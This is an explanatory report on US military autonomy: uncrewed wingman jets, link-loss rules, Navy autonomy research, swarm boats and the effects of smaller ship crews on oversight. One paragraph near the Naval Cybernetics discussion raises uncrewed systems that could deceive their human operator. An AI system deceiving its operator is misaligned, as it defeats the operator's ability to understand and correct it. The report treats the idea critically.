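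The February trial also used a new interface, but accounts of it differ. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reported that government software running directly on the F-22 had replaced the tablet. The other reports also mention this software, and AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026) adds that the pilot gave orders through Bashi, an interface made by Autonodyne. Neither detail rules out a tablet, since Bashi could run on one. Autonodyne took part again three months later, when an F-35 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20. The February trial probably had more of the system built into the fighter, but the pilot may still have used a tablet.

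In the later test, in May, the F-35 was parked on the ground and sent orders to the airborne drone through a satellite in low orbit. The test showed that the connection worked over a long distance, but the pilot's task was easier because he or she did not have to fly the F-35 while directing the drone.

In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a CCA prototype, Anduril's YFQ-44A, for the first time. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes the pilot as an airborne "quarterback" who gave broad orders, including simulated combat tasks, that the uncrewed jet's software interpreted and carried out. According to Airforce Technology, the Air Force did not say what the manoeuvres or tasks were, or whose autonomy software was on board, so outsiders can't use the flight to compare the companies competing to supply that software.

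All three F-22 trials used a single drone. Navy F-35 pilots have directed several at once from tablets in a simulator, according to State of Connecticut's *Navy F35 pilots train to wield drones with touchscreen tablets*. The F-22 trials also did not establish how well a pilot can direct a drone when an enemy interferes. After the October flight, Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* listed electronic interference and interrupted communications among the things the Air Force still had to test.

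### Firing a missile

In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. Mark Shushnar of Anduril described the sequence in *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026). After the jet took off, its software received a target track, a running estimate of where a target is and where it is going. An operator then told the jet to engage that target, and it fired.

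The missile launched in the live-fire test was inert, with no live warhead, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). The target existed only as data. A Turkish drone and an Australian one had each already fired a missile at a real target aircraft in December 2025.

The operator in this sequence approves an attack on a track, without necessarily seeing the aircraft it represents. In combat, that approval would be only as reliable as the sensors that produced the track. If the sensors misidentified an airliner as a bomber, the operator could follow every rule and still order an unintended engagement.

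The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* restates that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, said the tests had confirmed that the jets can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

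These statements are compatible if a person chooses the target and gives the order to fire, and the software then gets the jet into position, passes the target's details to the missile and times the release. Under Directive 3000.09, that would be semi-autonomous. If the parameters can be as broad as "anything hostile in this area", the jet would be autonomous, like the drone sent to destroy any radar it finds. White did not say how broad the parameters could be.

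The Air Force's promise also covers only how it will use the jets. A modest software change would probably be enough to let them run the same firing sequence without approval.

### Directing the jets from the ground

The person directing the aircraft does not have to be in a fighter. In an exercise that ended in April 2026, members of the Experimental Operations Unit flew the YFQ-44A from Edwards using a rugged laptop, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44 CCA Begins Testing with U.S. Air Force Experimental Operations Unit* (2026). Jensen said that on every flight the person controlling the jet was a "warfighter, not an engineer or test pilot". The laptop is part of Anduril's Menace-T system, which also includes two portable cases. The system let the airmen load the mission plan, start the taxi and take-off, give the jet new tasks in flight and collect its data afterwards.

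The Air Force's Portable Command and Control Enclave project aims to supply equipment of this kind to the small, scattered bases the service plans to use in the Pacific. Five companies, which the Air Force has not named, brought prototypes to an Air National Guard base in Springfield, Ohio, from 5 to 7 August 2026. In Coffman's *178th Wing hosts CCA C2E demonstration, accelerates next-generation capabilities*, Lieutenant Colonel Gregory Bieler, one of the officers in charge, says he wanted the prototypes out in the open and not "behind closed doors or in a vault somewhere". It rained during the event, and the Air Force considered that useful experience.

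Evaluators measured each ground station's weight, its size when packed on a pallet, and the time it took to switch on, connect and send a command. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Tests Ground Stations for Commanding CCAs, Eyes Contract Next Summer* reported that the companies received comments on packing, set-up and connectivity. The companies also demonstrated their software. These measurements suit equipment that airmen must carry and set up quickly, but they do not cover how well an operator can tell what a distant jet is doing or notice that it has misinterpreted a command. The next phase, on cloud computing, is due to run through spring 2027, with a contract planned for early summer.

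The Air Force has also discussed directing CCAs from larger crewed aircraft, such as the E-7, a radar plane whose crew manages air battles. An operator on the ground or aboard an E-7 can give the CCAs far more attention than a fighter pilot who must also defend their own aircraft. But the operator may be further away and depend on relays or satellites, which give an enemy more targets.

When a jet can be controlled from more places, more people could give it orders. A pilot might send a wingman north just as a ground operator calls it back to refuel. An Air Force spokesperson described the enclave as a way for "the right operator, with the right permissions" to control the aircraft. Those permissions will therefore have to specify whose order counts at any moment, and both people will need to know when control passes between them.

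### When the link fails

The Air Force's July announcement also said that a human operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". Nobody can guarantee that over a radio link, because an enemy may jam it, a mountain may block it, or the fighter at the other end may be shot down. The uncrewed jet then has to follow instructions it received before the link was lost.

The first decision is how long the fighter must be silent before the uncrewed aircraft treats the link as failed. A fighter trying to stay hidden transmits as little as possible, so some gaps will be deliberate. If the uncrewed aircraft reacts to every short gap, it will keep abandoning its task unnecessarily. If it waits too long, it will be acting on old orders. At 480 knots, it flies 16 nautical miles during a two-minute silence.

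Once the uncrewed aircraft treats the link as lost, it can hold, return or continue. Holding means circling at an agreed point until the link comes back. This suits a short interruption, and the pilot knows where to look for the aircraft. But circling uses fuel and makes the aircraft's position easy to predict, so the holding point has to be somewhere the enemy can't easily reach.

Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said in September 2024 that a CCA that lost its link would return to base by default. He wanted armed CCAs to stay under "tight control", including through secure line-of-sight radio, and said the service would not let aircraft carry out attacks uncontrolled. Returning is the most cautious choice, but Kendall acknowledged that it "takes them out of the fight". An enemy that jams the link for long enough can therefore remove a wingman from the battle, at least for that day,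 without shooting it down. The returning jet may also be unable to identify itself to friendly air defences, so its route and height home have to be ones that the defenders already expect.

The remaining choice is for the aircraft to continue its task. This makes jamming much less useful, and for some tasks the risk is small. A jet searching an empty stretch of sea could finish the search and deliver the results later. An armed jet on patrol is a harder case, because friendly aircraft may have moved into its area since its last update. Permission to continue the patrol also doesn't necessarily include permission to attack.

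A sensible rule could combine all three. The wingman might continue a harmless task for a few minutes, move to a holding point if the link stayed down, and go home when its fuel ran low. Kendall described only the default, before either prototype had flown, so the Air Force may since have chosen a more flexible rule. Pilots will need to memorise whichever rule it chooses, because once the link is lost, the rule is their only way to work out where the wingman is.

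## The Navy's Science of Autonomy research programme

The Navy's Science of Autonomy programme funds research into how machines could cope with situations for which nobody wrote a rule. An uncrewed wingman that loses its link follows a rule someone chose before take-off. That can work for a flight of a few hours, but a vessel that spends months at sea will meet situations its rules don't cover.

### What the programme pays for

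The programme belongs to Code 35, the Office of Naval Research department that deals mainly with aviation and weapons. Its basic research looks for new methods, while its early applied research examines whether methods that worked on paper or in simple laboratory experiments still work at the scale and complexity of naval operations. For example, a method that coordinates five small robots in a room with perfect radio contact may fail with 50 vehicles spread over 100 miles of sea.

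Besides small staffs and poor radio links, the Office of Naval Research lists some less obvious problems. A mission may continue long after the vehicle's initial information has become inaccurate, and long enough for a failure that engineers had not listed as possible. Users' skills vary widely, so the same software may have to serve both a specialist and a sailor with little training, and explain to each what it can do.

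Particular results are hard to trace to the programme, because researchers usually thank the Office of Naval Research and give a grant number without naming a programme, and many have several funders. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), for example, lists funding from the Office, the National Science Foundation and the research offices of the Air Force and the Army. Such papers still show what kind of work the Navy pays for.

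### Coordinating without a controller

Under decentralised control, each vehicle follows simple rules, using its own sensors and messages from nearby vehicles. The aim, according to Stack's 2019 briefing, is a versatile group of simple individuals that need little communication. If every vehicle instead sent its data to one command post and waited for orders, the group would stop working when the command post lost contact.

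Suppose four uncrewed boats patrol a coast. Boats A, B, C and D wait at the 1, 4, 7 and 10-mile marks, and each can talk only to the boats next to it. All four detect an unknown vessel offshore, but their sensors are poor, so they place it level with the 3, 6, 6 and 9-mile marks respectively. In each round of messages, every boat moves its estimate towards each neighbour's by a third of the difference. A receives 6 from B, so it changes its estimate from 3 to 4. B receives 3 from A and 6 from C, so it changes its estimate from 6 to 5.

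| Round of messages | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.3 |

The estimates converge on 6, the average of the original four, although no boat ever receives all four numbers. The boats then bid to investigate. Each bids its distance along the coast from the agreed point and passes on the lowest bid it has received. C is the closest, at about a mile, so it goes and the others stay. The operator only had to order the group to patrol the coast and investigate strangers.

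Suppose the link between B and C fails before the first message. A and B settle on 4.5, while C and D settle on 7.5. B wins the bidding in one pair and C in the other, so both leave the line for the wrong places, and nobody guards the nine miles between A and D. Each boat has followed its rules, so a sailor who checked any one of them would find nothing wrong. A faulty sensor can also mislead the whole group. If D had reported 33 instead of 9, the boats would have agreed on 12, which is beyond the end of the patrol line.

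Four boats in a row have three links, which can work or fail in only eight combinations. If 20 boats could all communicate with each other, there would be 190 links and far too many combinations to test. This is a good reason for the programme to insist on mathematical methods. Mathematicians can prove that this kind of averaging works as long as the links keep reconnecting the whole group, and the proof covers patterns of failure that nobody has tried. But the proof does not apply if part of the group stays cut off, which an enemy with a jammer will try to cause.

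Crewed ships have the same difficulty. In the Office of Naval Research's *Future Force* (2014), Anthony Seman described machinery systems with so many possible configurations that designers could not evaluate them all, and with interactions that could produce behaviour the design did not account for. Seman proposed more autonomy to choose good configurations and deal with the unplanned behaviour. This could relieve the crew of a lot of work, but it also makes them rely on software to manage a system they may no longer understand well enough to run by hand.

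Several university projects study how groups of vehicles can work together when communications are poor. Northeastern University's *Yong Receives ONR YIP Award To Help Create Autonomous Navy Ships* describes a $750,000 award for coordinating swarms when communication is limited or absent. Kevin Leahy received a similar award of $707,951 over three years to help teams of vehicles build a shared picture of their surroundings. WPI's *Professor Kevin Leahy Awarded Office of Naval Research Young Investigator Award* says his award supports a swarm project in Code 33, the Office's sea warfare department. Another part of the Office can therefore fund work that closely fits Science of Autonomy's description.

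### Deciding with poor information

A machine can learn by copying a skilled person, but the same behaviour often has more than one explanation. The Navy also has less suitable data for learning than companies do. According to Stack's briefing, industry has large collections of labelled pictures and text, while naval data come from sonar, magnetic and other sensors and contain few targets.

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), which credits the same Office grant as *Value Alignment Verification*, describes a way to act despite this uncertainty. The software assigns a probability to each possible explanation. It then scores each plan by combining its average result across all cases with its average in the worst few per cent. A person chooses how much weight each average gets.

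Suppose a boat's software has a record of a skilled pilot who always kept well offshore. It assigns a 90% probability that the pilot was avoiding shallow water and a 10% probability that the pilot was avoiding fishing nets near the coast. A fast route through deep water close to the coast scores 10 if the reason was shallow water, but minus 20 if it was nets. A slower route scores 7 and 6 respectively. The fast route has a slightly higher average score, 7 compared with 6.9. If the average and the worst tenth of cases count equally, the slower route scores 6.45 and the fast route scores minus 6.5.

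In the paper's simulations, the method did better than methods that ignored risk and methods that assumed the worst. But it can only weigh the explanations it is given. If the pilot stayed offshore to avoid a minefield and nobody listed that explanation, the calculation will not help. The person who sets the balance also does so before knowing what the boat will meet. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Stevens Faculty Awarded $900,055 ONR Grant to Study Underwater Robots* describes a three-year, $900,055 project that also studies risk, for underwater robots with partial information.

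Perception-based control addresses the related problem of having too little time. A conventional robot builds a map from its sensor data and then plans a route on the map, which can take too long in cluttered surroundings. Perception-based control connects the sensor data more directly to the steering, something like what bees do. Nearby objects sweep across the eye faster than distant ones, so a vehicle that turns away from the side where the image moves faster can stay in the middle of a gap without measuring distances.

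A team led by Boston University set out to study how people and animals use sight and other senses to navigate, and to turn the findings into algorithms for ground, aerial and underwater robots. Boston University's *BU-led Research Team Wins Competitive $7.5 million MURI Grant* (2019) presents the work under the heading "Advancing a Science of Autonomy", which suggests but does not establish a connection to the Navy programme. Reacting quickly to what it senses could make a vehicle safer in a crowded channel but harder to supervise, because a vehicle that reacts without building a map has none to show its operator.

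### Dividing the work between people and machines

People and software can share work through "play-calling", an idea borrowed from team sports. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* describes IMPACT, an Air Force system that used this approach. The operator chooses a play for a general goal, such as searching an area, and the software assigns vehicles to it. The operator can change any part of the play while it is under way, and the software reassigns vehicles accordingly. The operator can also authorise the software in advance to respond automatically to particular events. This saves time, but the operator has to decide before the event, with less information.

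A person can only correct a vehicle if they understand what it is doing. Operators of underwater vehicles may interrupt a mission because the vehicle did something unexpected. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (2022), which credits an Office of Naval Research contract and several British funders, addresses this problem. The method trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to reproduce the vehicle's choices. Another program then turns the branch that matches the current choice into a sentence, which might tell the operator that the vehicle is surfacing because its battery is low.

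The method needs only the vehicle's circumstances and its actions, so it can work with many kinds of autonomy software. Its weakness is that the sentence describes the tree, not the software that made the decision. The explanation is useful if the two usually agree, but when they disagree, the operator gets a clear, believable explanation and has no easy way to tell that it is wrong.

The machine could also ask for help, which would spare the operator from watching it constantly. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) compared a learned policy for sending alerts with fixed-threshold alerts and with no alerts. In three ten-minute sessions, each of 20 participants supervised a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. They could send the robot to a particular point, after which it resumed exploring by itself. They also had to accept or reject the label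 for each object it detected.

Giving participants this extra job made the test more realistic, since a supervisor at sea will usually have other work to do. But even a clear advantage for the learned alerts would be weak evidence that they would help on a month-long mission. Each person supervised one robot for ten minutes at a time, and a robot can alert its supervisor only if its radio works and its software detects that something is wrong.

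Experiments with teams of people and software give reasons for caution about reducing crews. Researchers often study teamwork with simulated drone crews like those in *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium*, in which a pilot, a photographer and a navigator, each with information the others need, have 40 minutes to photograph as many targets as they can. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on remote crews, reports that teams of people and software score significantly lower than all-human teams on coordinated awareness of the situation. It attributes this to software that does not anticipate what teammates will need, especially when something unexpected happens. If so, replacing a crew member with software could leave the team weaker in an emergency.

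### Checking a machine's priorities

Verification means showing that a machine will do what its designers intend. *Value Alignment Verification* looks for a short set of questions, like a driving test, that only a machine with the right priorities could pass. Suppose the designers want a boat to detour up to two miles to avoid a fishing net, but not three. They can have it choose between crossing the net and a two-mile detour, and then between crossing the net and a three-mile detour. A boat that takes only the two-mile detour has the right priority, and if its choices are consistent, the designers do not need to ask about any other distance.

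The paper shows that such a test of a machine's priorities can be exact if the machine is perfectly rational. For other machines, it proposes approximate tests and reports results from simple grid worlds and a driving simulation. This kind of testing takes less work than trying every situation. However, a boat could pass and still be unable to recognise a fishing net in the water. The programme lists safe operation in complex and uncertain surroundings as a separate challenge, which a test of priorities alone will not meet.

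### From research to swarm boats

The swarm boats are the Office's best-known example of decentralised control. Their software, CARACaS, took about a decade to develop, and some parts began as NASA technology for Mars rovers. It comes in a kit that fits almost any small boat, and it uses radar and camera data to choose a route and speed. Robert Brizzolara, the project's manager, described it in Defense One's *Inside the Navy's Secret Swarm Robot Experiment* (2014) as "replicating the functions that a human boat pilot would do", with team behaviours added.

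In August 2014 the Office tested a swarm of boats for two weeks on the James River in Virginia. According to the Office of Naval Research's *The Future Is Now* (2014), up to 13 boats escorted a valuable ship, then left it to surround a simulated enemy vessel. The boats operated "using either autonomous or remote control", so the swarm was smaller than the figure of 13 suggests. IEEE Spectrum reported that the use of five uncrewed boats was new. The boats steered themselves under supervision, but a human was in the loop for attacks because a sailor would have had to start any weapons fire.

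Matthew Klunder, then Chief of Naval Research, said such boats could have stopped the bombing of the USS Cole, in which a small boat full of explosives killed 17 sailors in 2000. His claim goes well beyond the evidence, because the test showed only that the boats could surround a vessel once they had detected a threat. The Cole was attacked in a harbour, where the defenders would first have had to recognise that the attackers' boat was not ordinary traffic.

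A second demonstration, in the lower Chesapeake Bay in October 2016, was closer to that problem. The Office of Naval Research's *Autonomous Swarmboats* (2016) describes four boats that patrolled an area and decided among themselves which one would approach an unknown vessel, much as the boats in the example did. The chosen boat classified the vessel as harmless or suspicious, while others helped to track it or continued the patrol. The task was harder than in 2014, but the Office did not publish how often the boats misclassified vessels.

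The aerial counterpart was LOCUST, a project to fire small drones from a tube in quick succession and have them share information in flight. The Office of Naval Research's *LOCUST* (2015) announced that nine drones had flown in formation without remote control, and that a launch of 30 from a ship would follow in 2016. It said a person would always monitor the mission and be able to take over. The formation flight is good evidence that the drones could coordinate their movements, but that is only a small part of the project's stated aim of overwhelming an enemy.

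Science of Autonomy ran neither the swarm boats nor LOCUST. Monch's *Dramatic New Possibilities for Autonomy in Future Naval Missions* quotes an officer from the sea warfare department as spokesman for the 2016 boats, and LOCUST had its own programme manager. The programme's basic research may have supplied ideas or trained people for both projects, but the announcements do not credit it. Duffie reported that Rachel Riley, the current Chief of Naval Research, counted both among the Office's successes alongside Sea Hunter. Because the Office paid for both projects, her judgement is weak evidence that the fleet uses them. Klunder had expected the boats to be in service within a year of the first test, but the Office was still demonstrating them two years later.

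Other parts of the Office of Naval Research also fund research on autonomy, and their aims can differ. *Naval Cybernetics* describes a programme in Code 34 for small, numerous and "consumable" vehicles. The programme's topics include when an uncrewed system can "deceive or trust the human". It is unclear from the page whether the human is an enemy or the operator. Research on deceiving an enemy is unsurprising, but a machine that could deceive its operator would defeat the purpose of Science of Autonomy's work on explanation.

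### The number of sailors

The Office made its boldest staffing claims about the boats. A patrol boat of this type normally needs three or four sailors, and officials said in 2014 that one sailor could oversee up to 20 boats. On those figures, one person overseeing 20 boats would replace 60 to 80 sailors. Popular Science's *Navy Demonstrates Swarm Of Armed Robot Boats* described one person on watch instead of 50 on the water. For LOCUST, the Office said only that drones needed fewer people to do multiple missions.

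The figure of 20 was a projection, since no more than 13 boats took part and some of those were under remote control. It also leaves out the people who fuel, repair, launch and recover the boats. Officials said the sailor would have to step in only if a boat did not respond as expected. The job could be harder than this suggests, because several boats could go wrong at once in a fight.

The Naval Research Advisory Committee's *How Autonomy Can Transform Naval Operations* (2012) found that uncrewed systems do not necessarily reduce the number of people needed. In the businesses its panel looked at, autonomy had made existing staff more effective without eliminating their jobs. The committee thought one operator should be able to command several vehicles, but said this was not typical at the time.

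Stack's briefing distinguishes between machines supporting people and people supporting machines, which these claims tend to conflate. When a machine supports a person, the right amount of human control depends on the mission, but the ideal number of people needed to steer a machine or rescue it when it gets stuck is zero. The sailor watching the swarm boats both keeps them running and decides whether they fire. Better software could eliminate the first job, and a Navy short of sailors would then be tempted to remove the sailor, even though that person also makes the firing decision.

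## What smaller crews and crewless ships do to oversight

A warship's crew does far more than the one sailor overseeing the swarm boats, and most of that work doesn't involve weapons. Sailors keep a lookout, check each other's work, repair faults, and deal with fires and floods. When the Navy takes people off a ship, this work moves to software, to people ashore or to another ship, or nobody does it.

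### Where the work goes

| Job | With a smaller crew | With no crew |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a lookout | Cameras and radar take over some of it, and some lookout posts disappear | Software does it, and a distant supervisor sees only what the vessel transmits |
| Checking each other's work | One person does two jobs, so some checks disappear | Software compares its own sensors, and the supervisor checks what reaches the screen |
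| Repairing faults | Shore workers and contractors do more, often after a delay | Spare systems take over until the vessel reaches port or another ship sends people |
| Controlling damage | Automatic pumps and sprinklers help a smaller team | Automatic systems do what they can, and nobody does the rest until help arrives |

Machines can take over lookout work fairly well. Cameras don't get tired, and radar can detect a ship long before a sailor could see it. A person on deck may still notice something no system was designed to detect, such as a smell of burning.

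A smaller crew can easily lose cross-checking without anyone noticing. If one sailor plots the ship's position and another checks it, the second looks unnecessary whenever the first gets it right. A supervisor ashore only partly replaces the second sailor, because someone who sees only what a system displays can repeat its mistake, as some air-defence crews have done.

Repairs can move ashore, but they take longer there. *Navy Readiness*, a September 2024 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes maintenance by sailors as the first defence against small defects becoming major problems. Sailors inspect, lubricate and calibrate equipment, replace parts, and sometimes take a machine apart completely. Work beyond their abilities waits for a maintenance period in port. Short periods usually last two to six weeks. Major ones can take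 six months or more and happen every two or three years. With fewer sailors aboard, a fault that one of them could have fixed in an afternoon can therefore go unrepaired for a long time.

Damage control is the hardest job to move off the ship because it needs many people at once. A crew just large enough for an ordinary day will be too small for a serious fire. Staff shortages ashore can also return work to the crew. GAO's *Navy Ship Maintenance* (2025) found that understaffed organisations were relying more on sailors, who have other duties, to prevent fires during maintenance. A fire during maintenance in 2020 caused more than $3 billion in damage.

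### The "optimal manning" cuts

In October 2001 the Navy began an "optimal manning" experiment on one cruiser and one destroyer to find out whether technology and fewer watch posts would allow smaller crews. According to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2010), the Navy stopped posting port and starboard lookouts in typical conditions at sea. It also merged watch posts, so that one sailor did the work of several. By 2009 its cruisers and destroyers officially needed about 20% fewer enlisted sailors than in 2001, and their actual crews were about 16% smaller.

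Part of the reduction came from a change in the hours the Navy expects each sailor to work. The Navy calculates crew size from this figure and the hours of work on the ship. In February 2002 it raised the figure from 67 hours a week to 70. On a simple calculation, a ship with 20,100 hours of work a week would then need 287 sailors instead of 300 to do the same work. GAO found that the Navy had not done the analysis its own guidance required before making this change.

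The Navy also measured only the work done at sea, because it had long assumed that crews were busier there than in port. Sailors told GAO that their work in port was growing, partly because of stricter rules on guarding ships. The shore workshops that helped them with repairs had lost capacity, so they could not take on all the work moved off the ships.

The Navy changed its training at the same time, replacing a six-month course for new officers with computer-based lessons and saving about $50 million a year. Leaders on 11 ships said that people trained with the new methods needed more teaching once aboard, and that the smaller crews had fewer people to teach them. This weakened cross-checking, because new arrivals were likely to make more mistakes and there were fewer people to catch them.

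In 2009 two senior commanders asked a panel under Philip Balisle, a retired vice admiral, to review the surface fleet. The panel concluded that readiness was "well below acceptable levels to support reliable, sustained operations at sea", according to the opening statement at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing prompted by its findings. It named optimal manning as one important cause of the ships' poor condition, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Head count*. Admiral Jonathan Greenert, then the Navy's second most senior officer, agreed that the Navy had "taken too much risk in things like optimal manning".

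According to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2012), the Navy concluded in 2010 that its efficiency measures had harmed the readiness of its ships and shortened their service lives. The Navy then began to restore the crews. The cuts had reduced spending on personnel, but GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) found that higher maintenance costs had offset the savings. Navy officials blamed the increase on smaller crews, longer deployments and other factors, and GAO did not work out how much each had contributed. The figures therefore don't prove that the cuts cost more than they saved, but they are a good reason to doubt any forecast of savings that counts only wages.

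The Navy later studied how sailors actually spend their week and changed how it calculates crew sizes. Its main class of destroyer now officially needs 32 more people, an increase of about 10%, and one class of amphibious ship needs 23 more. The Navy must also count work in port when it decides how many people a ship needs.

### Ships designed for small crews

Optimal manning took sailors off ships that the Navy had designed for larger crews. A ship designed for a small crew from the start might be a better test. The Navy had a strong reason to try such a ship, since the crew is the largest single cost over a ship's life, according to GAO's *Military Personnel* (2003).

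The Littoral Combat Ship is a small, fast warship for coastal waters. The Navy planned a core crew of about 40, with separate teams for the aircraft and for whichever mission equipment the ship carried. Contractors and shore staff would do much of the maintenance. The Navy added about ten sailors to the core crew when the first ship, USS Freedom, went to Singapore in 2013. Even so, GAO reported the next year that the crew had averaged about six hours of sleep a day, below the Navy's standard of eight.

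In 2016 the Navy moved to a crew of about 70, excluding the aircraft team. The increase from 40 to 70 overstates the error in the original estimate, because the larger figure includes specialists the Navy had previously counted separately. The core crew had still grown by a quarter, from about 40 to 50. An estimate like this is also difficult to correct after the ship is built, because every extra sailor needs somewhere to sleep.

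The Zumwalt destroyers automate jobs such as firefighting, and their planned crew was about 175, including the people who work with the aircraft. The Navy's main destroyers, which are much smaller, needed roughly 320 before the recent increase. The Navy built only three Zumwalts, so there is little evidence on how well the smaller crew works over many years. GAO found in 2017 that crews on newer ship classes had grown as the Navy gained experience with the ships, and might keep growing.

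### The 2017 collisions

Early on 17 June 2017, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan. Seven sailors died when their sleeping quarters flooded. The container ship was approaching from the right, so the Fitzgerald had to give way, but its officers acted too late. The officer in charge on the bridge had not called the captain, although the captain's orders required it.

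The Navy's investigators found failures in almost every check that should have caught the mistake. Sailors had not adjusted the radars properly. The bridge team and the sailors following radar tracks elsewhere in the ship did not share information well. Lookouts watched only the port side, while the danger was to starboard. Optimal manning had removed such lookouts in typical conditions years earlier, but that is not enough to blame the policy for this collision. The investigators counted the missing lookout as one of the watch team's failings. The National Transportation Safety Board, the civilian agency that investigates transport accidents, also faulted the Navy's oversight of scheduling, training and fatigue.

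On 21 August, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was approaching Singapore in heavy traffic before dawn. The sailor at the helm was struggling to control both steering and speed, so the captain ordered a second sailor to take over the speed. While making the change, the crew unknowingly moved the steering to the second sailor's station as well. The first sailor found that the wheel no longer worked and reported a loss of steering.

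The crew then tried to slow down. The touchscreen controls for the two propeller shafts were no longer linked, so at first the crew slowed only one shaft. This turned the ship further to port, into the path of a tanker, and ten sailors died in the collision.

The safety board found that the steering was in a backup mode that let the crew at one station take control without the agreement of the crew at the other. It mainly blamed the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. Several sailors on the bridge were on loan from a cruiser with a different steering system. Fatigue was a problem on this ship too. The Navy later decided to replace the touchscreen speed controls on its destroyers with physical ones.

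The McCain collision is weak evidence for larger crews, because the confusion began when the captain put an extra person at the controls. The crew lacked a clear indication of who was steering. The same problem could arise with an uncrewed vessel if a sailor on a nearby ship and an operator ashore can both send it orders.

The Navy studied the two collisions along with other accidents that year in its *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017). GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) lists overwork, fatigue and poor training as contributing factors in its summary of the Navy's findings. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2024) adds crewing shortfalls to these factors. A shortfall means a ship has fewer sailors than the Navy says it needs, which is a different problem from a ship designed to need few. None of these findings shows that a few more sailors would have prevented either collision.

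The size of the crews probably did help once the ships had been hit. Both destroyers had large holes below the waterline, and sailors stopped the flooding from spreading and kept the ships afloat.

### Tired crews and unfilled posts

The Navy introduced a policy on fatigue after the collisions, but its sailors still don't get enough sleep. GAO estimated from a 2020 survey that only 14% of officers had slept the recommended seven hours or more a day on their latest deployment, and that 67% had slept five hours or less. Navy data suggest that long periods without sleep impair sailors about as much as being drunk.

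Later figures for the whole surface fleet were no better. Sailors averaged 5.25 hours of sleep a day, according to GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2023), although Navy policy calls for at least 7.5 hours to be available for it. The average comes from voluntary surveys, and only 43% of sailors completed the 2022 one, so it may be off by a fair amount. Workload was the leading cause of poor sleep, followed by uncomfortable mattresses. Officials said crews on smaller ships such as minesweepers found it harder to follow the fatigue rules because they had fewer people to share the watches. This is a problem for any plan to shrink a crew without reducing its work.

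Many ships also have fewer people than their official crew size. In November 2023 the Navy needed 84,379 enlisted sailors on its carriers, surface ships and attack submarines but had 70,705, about 16% too few. Some of the sailors it had were ill, on leave or helping another ship. GAO found that about 83% of the sailors assigned to one aircraft carrier in port reported for work on a sample day. If both percentages applied to a ship that needed 300 enlisted sailors, it would have 252 assigned and about 209 at work. The number at work would be higher at sea, where nobody can be on leave ashore.

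In the same study, 63% of executive officers, who are second in command of their ships, said it was moderately to extremely difficult to complete repairs at sea with the sailors they had.

GAO also found that the Navy has counted some junior sailors as filling senior posts, so a ship could look fully crewed but lack the experienced person who is supposed to check everyone else's work. In May 2026, GAO was still waiting for evidence that the Navy had removed the rules that allowed this.

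GAO's Diana Maurer told a Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that shortages were still preventing sailors from completing maintenance. By then, the Navy had dealt with one of the seven recommendations in the September 2024 report (Maurer, 2026, *Military Readiness*). It has put an office in charge of fatigue and expects to decide by September 2027, ten years after the collisions, how to fund and introduce a solution.

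### From Sea Hunter to the September order

The Navy's experience with crewless ships began with Sea Hunter, a submarine tracker developed by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for high-risk research. Leidos, which built the ship, announced in 2019 that Sea Hunter had sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back with no permanent crew. People from an escort ship had boarded for short visits to check the electrical and propulsion systems. The voyage was therefore good evidence that the ship could navigate by itself, but weaker evidence that its systems could keep running without people on board to check them.

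Leidos tried to solve that problem with Seahawk, which it delivered in 2021. The company kept Sea Hunter's three-hulled shape but redesigned the machinery to "run for months at a time without maintenance or a crew", as an executive put it in The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*. DARPA went further with Defiant, which it christened in August 2025 and which has no living quarters or other provision for people at sea. DARPA wanted the ship to have spare systems so it could tolerate faults, and to be simple enough for small shipyards to maintain.

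The Navy had trouble turning such experiments into a fleet. The Maritime Executive's *GAO*, an article on an audit published in June 2026, lists several reasons. Leaders and their priorities kept changing, crewless ships competed with crewed ones for money, and the Navy fixed detailed requirements before the technology was ready. The Navy had responded in late 2025 by putting its uncrewed projects under one office, led by Rebecca Gassler. She lost the job in August 2026 after eight months, so the turnover in leaders has continued.

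In March 2026 the Navy also replaced its Modular Attack Surface Craft programme with a "marketplace" for medium unmanned surface vessels (MUSVs). Companies bring a working vessel, and the Navy doesn't pay for its development up front. Seven companies completed the first at-sea tests, Ceder reported. Two companies that had competed in the earlier programme, Blue Water Autonomy and Saildrone, are suing the Navy over their exclusion.

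The Navy asked for vessels that could travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, which would take 100 hours. The 26-hour trial run on a single order was much easier, with a minimum distance about a seventh as long and an average speed of 14 knots. The run is reasonable evidence that a vessel can operate for a day without help, but its machinery may still fail in the third week.

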